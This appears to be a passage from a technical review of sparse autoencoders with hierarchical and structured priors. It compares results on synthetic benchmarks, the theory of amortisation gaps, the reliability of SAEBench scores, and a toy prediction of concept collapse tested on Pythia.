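### What each method fixes in advance

| Method | Levels | Children per parent | How links arise | Can a child fire alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 2 | 16 or 64, one active | Fixed before training | No |
| Tree SAE | 2 or 4 | Varies | Dead latents move to parents with large errors | No |
| Feature forest | 4 | Varies | Similar encoder directions | Yes |
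| Matching pursuit | None | None | No links, only an order of selection | Yes |

The hierarchical autoencoder makes the strongest assumptions. It can activate only one child of each parent, so "golden retriever" and "puppy" cannot both be active if they are children of "dog". Tree SAE leaves the number of children open but fixes how many latents each layer contains and how many of them can be active. In the two-layer version with an L0 of 32, for example, 26 active latents come from the first layer and six from the second. The forest fixes the size of each level, its target L0 and the share of latents without a parent.

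All three trees allow at most one parent per latent, but Bussmann and colleagues found that many latents in nested dictionaries had several. A strict gate also causes problems when the evidence for a child is clearer than for its parent. In one of the graphs that Grandien and colleagues built, "egg" was a child of "chicken", but a picture can show an egg clearly without showing a chicken. A gated autoencoder would have to activate "chicken" anyway or leave "egg" inactive. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate for Tree SAE, mainly because the strict one leaves too many latents dead.

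## What larger synthetic tests found

Nested and matching-pursuit autoencoders both did well on toy trees with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where no features had to be in superposition. Two studies from 2026 used harder data, with hundreds or thousands of features in superposition, including parents and children. In one study, the nested autoencoder recovered the features best out of five architectures. The other tested only plain L1 autoencoders and found that almost no features had their own latent.

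### The benchmark's data

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes a standard dataset of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active on an average input. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Siblings never fire together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The intended firing rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and typical strengths are between 4 and 5.

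The features also have weak random correlations. With the standard settings, the Gaussian variables underlying two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative, and the features' firings are correlated even less. Most of the dependence between features therefore comes from the trees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows how many features such a model has, so this level of superposition is plausible but unconfirmed.

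They recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect autoencoders for language models to have fewer latents than features too. The narrow width encourages hedging, but a perfect score is still possible because MCC and F1 ignore features that have no latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same dataset and includes an artificial control whose 4,096 latents copy the first 4,096 features exactly. The control scores 1 on both measures.

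### Recovery and reconstruction disagree

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each architecture on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal, and came between the other two in both feature recovery and variance explained.

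The Matryoshka autoencoders got worse at low L0, where many of their latents almost never fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to how the autoencoders were trained rather than to nesting itself, because reviving dead latents prefix by prefix reduced the problem.

This is the best evidence so far that a structured prior improves recovery in superposition, but the data suit nesting unusually well. The generator assigns features to the trees in order of frequency, so a parent's intended frequency is never lower than its child's. Matryoshka training puts common features first, so here it also tends to put parents before children. The shortest prefix has 128 latents, which matches the number of roots.

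The reported experiments change the shape of the trees but never remove them, so they don't show how much of Matryoshka's lead depends on hierarchy. When Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK. This suggests that hierarchy matters for the lead, though the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

Even the best autoencoder scored well below supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. A JumpReLU latent fires by the same rule, so a one-pass encoder could in principle detect these features much better than any of the trained autoencoders did. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tuned each probe's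 threshold for F1, and the autoencoders' scores cover whichever features their latents matched.

No L0 brought an autoencoder close to the probes. Raising it improved recall but lowered precision.

### Why matching pursuit fits noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how superposition affects each method by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and matching pursuit explained more variance while its MCC and F1 fell. The other architectures explained less variance, as expected.

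They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps. After it has chosen latents for the strongest features, it keeps choosing directions that fit the residual, the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. Among thousands of directions, one will always fit a little. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 2% of a random residual's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. Choosing that direction improves the reconstruction, but it may activate a latent whose feature is absent.

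In the earlier toy test by Costa and colleagues, the encoder could stop once the residual was small, but the benchmark's version always takes the full number of steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and had no demonstrated benefit. Early stopping might still reduce this fault, since the encoder would have fewer steps in which to fit noise.

### Changing the data

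The ranking stayed mostly the same when the dataset changed. On trees with two children per parent and six levels below the root, Matryoshka still had the best recovery and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, while the L1 autoencoder did poorly on every score. Making all features rarer left the general pattern unchanged.

Stronger correlations raised the explained variance of every architecture except Matryoshka, which had trouble with dead latents. They also lowered F1 slightly and had mixed effects on MCC. Hedging would produce this combination of better reconstruction and worse detection. However, the generator scales correlations down when they would become too large. By a rough calculation, the Gaussian numbers for two features typically have a correlation of only about 0.08 even at the strongest setting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strongly correlated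 features, for which a correlated prior should matter most.

The main exception came when each feature's strength fluctuated more. Raising the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to 10 improved MCC but lowered F1 for every architecture. Very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, but weak firings are hard to tell from interference. The plain L1 autoencoder had the best MCC in this setting, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

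Part of the drop in F1 may come from the scoring. Feature strengths are drawn with a mean of about 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, so roughly a third are negative, and the generator's ReLU sets those to zero. Under the benchmark's stated definition, the feature still counts as present on those inputs, but it adds nothing to the activation, so no method can detect it.

### A test of recovery against merging

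The other large test, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* by Alexis Plascencia, takes up open problem MAIS-O43, which is to map when a trained autoencoder recovers a known dictionary and when it merges parent and child features. The problem comes from the MAIS repository, a public collection of mathematical problems linked to the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026).

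A proof for one parent feature and one child feature shows that if every activation gets the best possible code, the absorbed dictionary ({v₁, u} in the dog example) has the lowest L1 loss. The proof doesn't show whether training finds the same solution when there are many features.

The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. Each feature fires independently on 1 in 32 inputs, with a strength between 1 and 2. In a nested pair, the child fires only if the parent does. The protocol combines eleven shares of nested pairs, from none to all, with five L1 penalties, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents). It calls for 20 autoencoders with different starting points for each of the 165 combinations.

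An autoencoder recovers the dictionary if every feature has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A latent d merges features i and k if

‖d − αvᵢ − βvₖ‖ ≤ 0.05, with α ≥ 0.1 and β ≥ 0.1

and its cosine with each of the two features is at most 0.9. The absorbed direction u meets this test, since it is an exact combination of two features and has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

The merge test misses many mixtures, so finding no merges doesn't mean that the latents are pure. The hedged latent from the dog example, 0.957v₁ + 0.290v₂, is close enough to "dog" to count as a match instead. A blend of many features also fails the test, because a merge can have at most 0.25% of its squared length outside its two features.

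### Neither outcome occurred

Plascencia ran the exact protocol on ten of the 165 combinations, which gave 200 autoencoders. None recovered the dictionary or contained a merge. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches (0.4%) between a feature and its own latent passed the 0.95 cutoff.

Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect. By a rough calculation, the error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. The median feature had a cosine similarity of between 0.47 and 0.73 with its best-matching latent, depending on the setting. Random directions would score about 0.35, so the latents were better aligned with the features than chance but still far from matching them.

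The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In the setting with the best median cosine, about 115 of the 256 latents were active on an average input, compared with about six true features. This count includes even tiny activations, down to a threshold of 10⁻⁸. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, poor alignment and dense codes the diffuse phase.

Alignment was best at a penalty of 0.003 and worse at 0.01. All of these penalties are weak. With this loss, even a penalty of 0.01 lowers an isolated latent by only 0.01, while the features have strengths of at least 1. In Conjecture's toy experiment, too weak a penalty also gave good reconstruction with the wrong directions, so a stronger penalty might help here. However, the decline at 0.01 is a reason for doubt, and the protocol doesn't include higher penalties.

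By the strict measure, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more than changing the penalty did. At one setting, the larger dictionary raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Two checks and a confound

To test whether slow training explained the result, Plascencia doubled the training of the 20 autoencoders from the best 256-latent setting to 400,000 updates. Their median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

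The optimiser was another possible cause, because the protocol computes each update from all 262,144 training samples, whereas researchers usually train on small random batches. Plascencia repeated the same setting with batches of 4,096. Training was 64 times faster and reached almost the same median cosine, 0.739. Plascencia then used the faster method to train another 3,300 autoencoders across all 165 combinations, and again found no recoveries or merges. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough. The best combination matched an average of 4.6% of features.

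Both checks make the result more convincing for this dataset and this kind of autoencoder. But they reuse the same feature directions, and the second also reuses the same samples, so other random draws might give different results.

The share of nested pairs made little difference to alignment, but this doesn't show that nesting is harmless. A child in a nested pair fires on only 1 in 1,024 inputs instead of 1 in 32, so nesting makes child features rarer as well as dependent on their parents. It also lowers the average number of active features from 8 to about 4, which should make features easier to separate and could offset any harm from the dependence.

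The benchmark's rate correction would not solve this, because parent and child have the same target rate here and the corrected child would fire every time the parent did. A better control would compare the uncorrected nested data with data in which the same features fire independently on 1 in 1,024 inputs. Plascencia recommends a control with matched frequencies but has not run one.

### Recoverable in principle

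These failures might seem to contradict Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), who argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that sparse coding can recover features in superposition. They start from a theorem that a network trained on classification can represent the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation, which would make those variables directions in activation space. They then apply the compressed-sensing bound, under which recovering K active features out of N takes on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions.

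Ignoring the unknown constant, this formula gives about 28 for Plascencia's 64-dimensional data with no nesting and about 210 for the 768-dimensional benchmark. Neither dataset looks hopeless by this standard.

But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge does not hold in superposition. The compressed-sensing result also assumes known directions, while an autoencoder has to learn them and can get stuck in a poor solution. Even with known directions, finding the sparsest code is computationally hard in general. The theory therefore suggests that the activations can contain enough information, but doesn't guarantee that a trained autoencoder will extract it.

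### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

The encoder is one reason for the shortfall. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ pointing up and left, and v₃ pointing down and left. If at most two features are active and strengths cannot be negative, every activation has exactly one correct code.

The strength of feature 1 is the activation's dot product with (1, 0.58) when features 1 and 2 are active, and with (1, −0.58) when features 1 and 3 are active. A ReLU latent has only one set of weights, so it cannot give the correct strength in both cases, but a solver that searches for the best code on each input can.

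*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a more general version of this as its main theorem. The theorem covers sparse features in fewer dimensions than there are features, where two or more features can be active together. Under the usual compressed-sensing conditions, an encoder with one linear layer and one nonlinearity cannot return the correct code for every possible activation, so its amortisation gap is never zero. Mencattini and colleagues add that a more flexible encoder closes the gap only if training also finds the best codes.

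O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and scored the codes with the activity version of MCC. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one, and optimising the code separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding beat the ordinary autoencoder by more than 10% on the codes and about 10% on the directions. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active.

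Some of sparse coding's advantage may simply come from the ReLU encoder's inability to output negative values. O'Neill and colleagues describe the strengths as draws from a standard Gaussian, half of which are negative. This wouldn't explain the gain from the extra hidden layer if the encoder with that layer also ended in a ReLU. The tests used independent features and did not include JumpReLU or TopK autoencoders.

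The theorem is compatible with the high scores of the benchmark's probes because it concerns exact strengths on every possible input, while F1 measures only whether a latent fires on the right inputs. A single weighted sum was nearly always enough to detect the features that the probes covered. The encoder's form therefore probably explains little of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974, and the way autoencoders learn without labels probably explains more. Nobody has reported similar probes for Plascencia's data, where the encoder may be a larger obstacle.

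A more flexible encoder does not reliably help either. Matching pursuit has one, and its flexibility let it fit noise on the benchmark. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were much easier to describe in words than ordinary ones, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6. Latents from iterative sparse coding were no easier to describe, which they attribute to poor tuning.

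### Why the two tests may disagree

The two studies probably reach such different results because they test different regimes, though neither has tested this hypothesis. The regimes differ most obviously in density. Without nesting, Plascencia's data have 0.125 active features per dimension, compared with 0.044 in the benchmark.

A feature stands out more clearly when fewer features are active or there are more dimensions. Suppose k features of equal strength are active in n dimensions, with random directions. Projecting the activation onto an absent feature's direction then gives a sum of k small overlaps, whose standard deviation is about √(k/n) times the strength of an active feature. An active feature therefore stands about 2.8 standard deviations above the interference in Plascencia's data and about 4.8 in the benchmark.

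Density can't be the whole explanation, though. When all pairs were nested, Plascencia's data had only 0.064 active features per dimension, and there was still no recovery. Korznikov and colleagues' data had 0.2, yet TopK recovered almost every feature when all were equally common.

The activation rule seems a more likely explanation. Song and colleagues also found that TopK recovered directions well on dense toy data where a standard ReLU autoencoder did not. The L1 autoencoder did poorly on the benchmark with deep trees, and Plascencia tested only L1 autoencoders. However, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost nothing on Korznikov and colleagues' data, so a newer activation rule does not guarantee success.

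The amount of training data also differs. Plascencia's autoencoders saw the same 262,144 samples repeatedly, and a nested child appears in only about 256 of them. The benchmark's autoencoders trained on 200 million samples, in which a feature firing at the lowest intended rate would appear about 100,000 times.

Finally, the two studies score success differently. No autoencoder in the benchmark's main test could have met Plascencia's definition of recovery, because 4,096 latents cannot match 16,384 features one to one. Many latents could also score poorly even with an average F1 of 0.88. But strict thresholds explain only part of the disagreement, since a median cosine below 0.75 indicates poor recovery of directions even without a cutoff.

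Training TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Plascencia's data would help distinguish between these explanations. It should also be quick, because training 20 L1 autoencoders with small batches took less than ten minutes.

Such a test would also show whether a structured prior can help in the diffuse phase, since Plascencia didn't test any. Plascencia notes that methods for handling hierarchy assume latents that already roughly match features, so there may be little for them to organise in this phase. But a nested loss shapes the dictionary from the start of training, and a parent in this data is 32 times as common as its nested child, which should help nesting put the two in the right order. Neither study included group penalties, autoencoders with built-in trees, or correlated Gaussian priors, so their results don't directly show how well those methods recover features at this scale.

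## What toy results can and cannot show about real networks

If a structured autoencoder recovered every feature in both of these tests, we would still have to make two assumptions to conclude that it would recover a language model's features. The first is that the model has the kind of structure the prior encodes, in roughly the amounts the experimenter chose for the tests. The second is that the model's features are single directions. Because the model's true features are unknown, we would also need an indirect measure that can distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones to check the conclusion.

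### Priors that match their test data

If the feature directions are known, a standard result in Bayesian statistics is that the posterior mean under the distribution that generated the data estimates the feature strengths with the lowest possible average squared error. No other prior can therefore give a lower error than one that matches the generating distribution, if the encoder uses the matching prior optimally.

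In several of the successes so far, including Mencattini and colleagues' image prior and matching pursuit on conditionally orthogonal features, the toy data nearly matches the structure the method assumes. These results don't show that language models have that structure. Tests with a mismatch, such as groups of the wrong width, are more relevant to real use because no prior will match a real network exactly.

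Tuning can also fit a method to its test data. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, repeatedly modified the Matryoshka autoencoder, tested it on the synthetic benchmark and built on the changes that raised the score. A researcher who helped create the benchmark gave occasional hints. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

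One of the changes made the encoder process each input twice. The encoder selects its latents, subtracts their reconstruction from the activation, and reads the remainder. It then adds 0.3 times these new readings to the original ones and selects again. This version seemed to break on language models, and the researcher couldn't distinguish any effect from noise when the weight was below 0.3. The researcher suspects that much of the gain came from over-optimising for one synthetic dataset, and plans to build a set of datasets with different properties.

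### Evidence of hierarchy in language models

Park and colleagues found some evidence that language models have the hierarchies that nested and tree-based autoencoders are designed to capture. The evidence comes from the unembedding layer, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. Muchane and colleagues built on this work in their hierarchical autoencoder.

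*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method works only for single-token concepts, so it can't test whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a kind of baseball player. The paper therefore studies multi-token entities in the intermediate layers, where researchers also usually train autoencoders. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of hierarchical concepts to word co-occurrence in text.

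This makes it plausible that hierarchy is common, but setting a prior also requires an estimate of how common. Two-thirds of the benchmark's features are in trees, and nobody has measured the corresponding share in a language model. Grandien and colleagues could link about a third of a flat autoencoder's latents into a graph, but they used image data, and absorption hides links because an absorbed parent does not fire when its child does.

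Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge in *SynthSAEBench* that they don't know how to set the number of features, the strength of the correlations, or the amount of hierarchy and superposition. They also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model.

The quantities we can't measure in real networks matter most when a method needs tuning. In the toy experiments on balanced nesting, for example, the best prefix weight depended on how often the child features fired, which nobody knows for a language model. A qualitative finding is more likely to carry over if it held in several toy models with different settings, as the finding that nesting discourages absorption did.

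### Features that are not single directions

Structured priors keep an assumption shared by all methods that use one direction per latent. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what each activation rule assumes about the shape of a concept. They treat the rule as a projection from the encoder's readings to the nearest code the rule allows. For ReLU, this is the nearest code with no negative values. For TopK, it is the nearest code with no negative values and at most K nonzero entries.

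A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. But if three equally common concepts lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, any latent that fires at 0 also fires at −1 or 1, so its precision for the middle concept is at most 0.5 and its F1 at most 0.67.

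TopK allows the same number of active latents for every input, although some concepts need one dimension and others need many. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on synthetic clusters in 128 dimensions and found that it reconstructed a cluster poorly when the cluster had more than K dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted somewhat better to clusters of different dimensions, but did poorly in a two-dimensional test where no flat boundary could isolate one of the concepts.

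Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation to each latent's learned prototype, then converts the distances into nonnegative values that add up to 1, many of them zero. A latent can therefore respond to a bounded region, such as the neighbourhood of 0 in the example above. SpaDE did better on the synthetic clusters, and the researchers report similar advantages on a small model trained on formal languages and on an image model.

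Hindupur and colleagues built the clusters to violate the older methods' assumptions, so part of SpaDE's advantage also comes from the test's design. SpaDE makes its own assumption. Its values add up to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of dictionary directions plus a bias, whereas superposed features add together. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best architecture unless it accounts for enough properties of the data.

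Curved features could also produce false hierarchies. If a model represents the months as a ring, a nested autoencoder might use an early latent for a wide arc covering the summer and later latents for June, July and August. The result would look like a parent with three children, although the model has one two-dimensional feature. The large synthetic tests contain no curved features, so they can't show how often this happens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features, but expect evaluation on such data to be difficult.

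### Whether failure on a toy carries over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso learn more from failures on their benchmark than from successes. They call it a lower-bound test, because an architecture that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. They also use it to respond to the common explanation that autoencoders fall short on real networks because some features are nonlinear. If autoencoders still miss features when every feature is perfectly linear, nonlinearity can't be the only reason.

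The second argument is sound, but the first holds only if the toy is at least as easy as the network in every way that matters, and linear features make it easier in only one way. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* says that the team deliberately made the dataset difficult. It calculates that ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have a typical largest overlap below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark.

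Higher firing rates could also make a toy model harsher, because more active features cause more interference. The earlier estimate of √(n/k), for k active features in n dimensions, puts an active feature about 4.8 standard deviations above the interference in the benchmark and about 2.8 in Plascencia's data without nesting.

Whether the benchmark is harsher than Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, depends on the model's unknown L0. An L0 of 200, the value suggested by the decoder-overlap measure, gives 3.4, and the benchmark would be easier than the model. An L0 of 50 gives 6.8, and the benchmark would be harsher. Plascencia's data would be harsher than the model in both cases, so the failure on that data is weaker evidence about language models. A trained network may also arrange its directions so that features that fire together interfere less than they would with randomly drawn directions.

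The benchmark's harshness probably doesn't explain its ranking of architectures, since the ranking stayed much the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made every feature rarer. But a ranking could mislead if the toy model lacks a structure that a method is designed for. For example, a benchmark with only one-dimensional features would have made the grouped latents of Dalili and Mahdavi look like a failure, even though they did much better than TopK on large features.

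Several of the benchmark's results match patterns seen in language models. For example, nested autoencoders score well despite weaker reconstruction. This match is the strongest support for the lower-bound argument, but researchers had observed these patterns before the benchmark existed, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting a new one would be.

A toy failure is most informative when its cause is clear and would also be present in a real network. For example, matching pursuit tends to fit accidental overlaps, which occur in any network with superposition. Another example comes from the discussion of the autonomous-research post. The researcher gave a decoder the true activity of the features and trained only its 4,096 directions, but MCC reached only about 0.87. Since the activity was perfect, the remaining error must come from learning the directions, most likely through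 hedging. Hedging would probably affect language models as well if they, like the toy model, have more features than the autoencoder has latents.

### How noisy the tests on real models are

A method that does well on toy data still needs testing on a real model, and researchers usually do this with a collection of tests called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* first checked whether the tests give consistent scores when repeated. It scored one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds, then calculated how much two single scores must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

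| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Descriptions in words | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, two autoencoders would have to differ by almost as much as the average score. The two concept-erasure tests, the last two in the table, also had a more basic fault. With 500 latents switched off, their scores fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

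The audit also trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many shorter prefixes each training step used. It trained each variant from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best from each of the three starting points, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by chance.

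The audit checked whether the scores track feature recovery by running versions of three of the tests on 35 autoencoders trained on the synthetic benchmark. Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.8 for tasks based on single features that the autoencoders were expected to learn. For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was near zero at the standard setting. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 when 10 latents were switched off but −0.64 when 500 were, and even with 10 switched off, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

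Using a toy model to judge the tests that are supposed to show whether toy results carry over is somewhat circular. The correlation for the spurious correlation removal test ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 depending on the synthetic data, so the exact values mean little. But the noise and the falling scores came from Gemma itself, and they are reason enough to distrust both concept-erasure tests.

This weakens part of the case for nested dictionaries, because they made large gains on these two tests on Gemma. It may also explain why the best prefix weights differed between the tests. The audit did not cover the absorption rate, since that measures one specific failure rather than general quality. The rate's drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too large to be noise, but nobody has reported how much the rate varies between runs on the same autoencoder.

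Sparse probing did best in the audit, but a good probing score doesn't prove recovery either. Shi and colleagues describe a control by Korznikov and colleagues in which the autoencoders' learned directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several indirect tests, and according to the audit, probing was one of them.

The audit cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes using a few autoencoder latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations when training data were scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data. This is a serious problem for using autoencoders as classifiers, but it doesn't show that they recover no features. On the synthetic benchmark, supervised probes also beat autoencoders that had recovered many features, because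 the probes learned from labels.

### Agreement between training runs

When the true features are unknown, researchers can also train the same autoencoder from several random starting points and look for latents that appear every time. Paulo and Belrose, cited in the audit, found that only about 30% of latents recurred. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), every setting tested on GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Pythia had a substantial group of stable latents and another group that changed between runs.

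TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable. HierarchicalTopK, which adds structure to the sparsity objective, was more stable than TopK but explained less variance. Agreement between runs also clearly distinguished autoencoders trained on GPT-2 from those trained on a version with random weights, so it can help identify latents that have convincing descriptions but don't recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

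Instability is a good reason to doubt a latent, but stability is weaker evidence in its favour. In the dog example, the absorbed dictionary has a lower L1 penalty than the true one, so every run could converge on the same wrong answer. A structured prior can also make runs agree by narrowing the range of possible solutions. Whether the solution they agree on is correct still depends on whether the prior fits the network.

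### A toy prediction on a real model

*HiPACE* shows how much can change between a toy prediction and its test on a language model. It predicts when an autoencoder will represent several related concepts with one shared direction. The paper calls this absorption, but "collapse" is a less confusing name because absorption usually means the reverse. In ordinary absorption, a child concept's latent takes over the parent's direction, whereas here the children lose their latents to the parent.

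The toy has a parent direction v and a perpendicular direction rᵢ for each child, all of length 1. Each child has the direction

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where α measures how much a child differs from its parent. When k children are active, the activation is the sum of their directions:

h = kv + α Σ rᵢ

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. A dictionary of children reconstructs the activation exactly with k latents, at a cost of λk. A dictionary containing only the parent uses one latent at strength k. It misses the k perpendicular parts, each with a squared length of α², so its cost is α²k + λ. The two costs are equal when

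λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this value, the parent alone gives a lower loss. If α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. At k = 2 and λ = 0.5, both dictionaries have a loss of exactly 1.

When only one child is active, using the child's own latent gives a loss of λ and using the parent latent gives α² + λ, so collapse never lowers the loss. The prediction therefore does not apply to mutually exclusive siblings, such as the breeds in the dog example, or to the siblings in the synthetic benchmark.

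The formula also compares only two dictionaries. With enough latents, a dictionary with one latent for each pair of children would reconstruct any two active children exactly, with a total loss of λ, which is lower than that of either dictionary. This is the same problem as with the dictionary of colour and shape combinations. The threshold therefore shows only when the parent is better than the children, not when it is the best choice overall.

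If the first latent already points along v, nesting lowers the threshold to α², because activating a latent for each rᵢ then adds λ to the loss and reduces the error by α². Nesting therefore makes collapse easier in this model, even though it reduces absorption in the usual sense. The paper notes that the two results concern different failures and so don't conflict.

The researchers tested the formula on 30 combinations of family size and α². For each, they calculated the two costs on 20,000 samples and found the penalty at which the parent had the lower cost on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. All 30 values were within 5.3% of the prediction. They trained no autoencoders for this check, which compares the same two costs that define the threshold, so it mainly confirms the algebra and the use of the most common k to represent all samples. When they trained TopK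 autoencoders on 16 combinations, 12 changed within one step of the predicted latent budget. The other four kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children.

To test this on a real network, the researchers used public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories. TopK has no λ, and the number of children active in each activation, k, is unknown, so they used the family size K in place of k and estimated α² from how much the activations of a family's members varied. Families with a higher threshold should collapse less.

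They registered their first measure in advance. It was the share of each family's members that had the same most active latent, and they predicted that its correlation with the threshold would be −0.6 or lower. Across 50 families, the correlation was +0.41, the opposite sign from the prediction. Versions of the test on other layers and on the larger Pythia-410M also failed to reach −0.6.

The researchers blame much of the result on family size. In a family of K members, a latent is the most active one for about 1/K of the members by chance alone, so small families get higher scores. The threshold is also higher for small families because it contains K/(K − 1). Both effects push the correlation upwards. After the researchers corrected the score for chance, the correlations were close to zero, so the registered test gave no support for the theory even without this problem.

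A later measure, developed on the same 50 families, compares how closely the autoencoder's directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match its individual members. The shared direction was an average at layer 6 and a principal component at layer 11. After controlling for family size, the measure's correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11.

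The researchers fixed every step of the procedure before testing new families. The correlations were −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 families at layer 11. None of 500 sets of randomly mixed families gave a correlation as strong. This is good evidence that the new measure detects a real pattern in this model rather than a coincidence in the first 50 families.

The correlation is much weaker evidence for the formula. With family size held fixed, only α² varies in the threshold, so the test can't confirm the factor k/(k − 1). A correlation also doesn't show where the threshold is. If the members of a family vary more, their shared direction explains less of each activation, and many kinds of autoencoder would probably represent that direction less strongly. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't controlled for word frequency and several other differences between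 families.

Two further experiments leave the same question open. In the first, adding together the activations of one to four children raised the reading along the parent direction. Almost any autoencoder would probably show this, because each child's activation already contains some of the parent. In the second, adding the parent direction to Pythia's layer 6 made the model favour the parent category, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect, 0.0523. The family's directions therefore influence the model's output, but the experiment doesn't show whether the parent has a separate role from its children.
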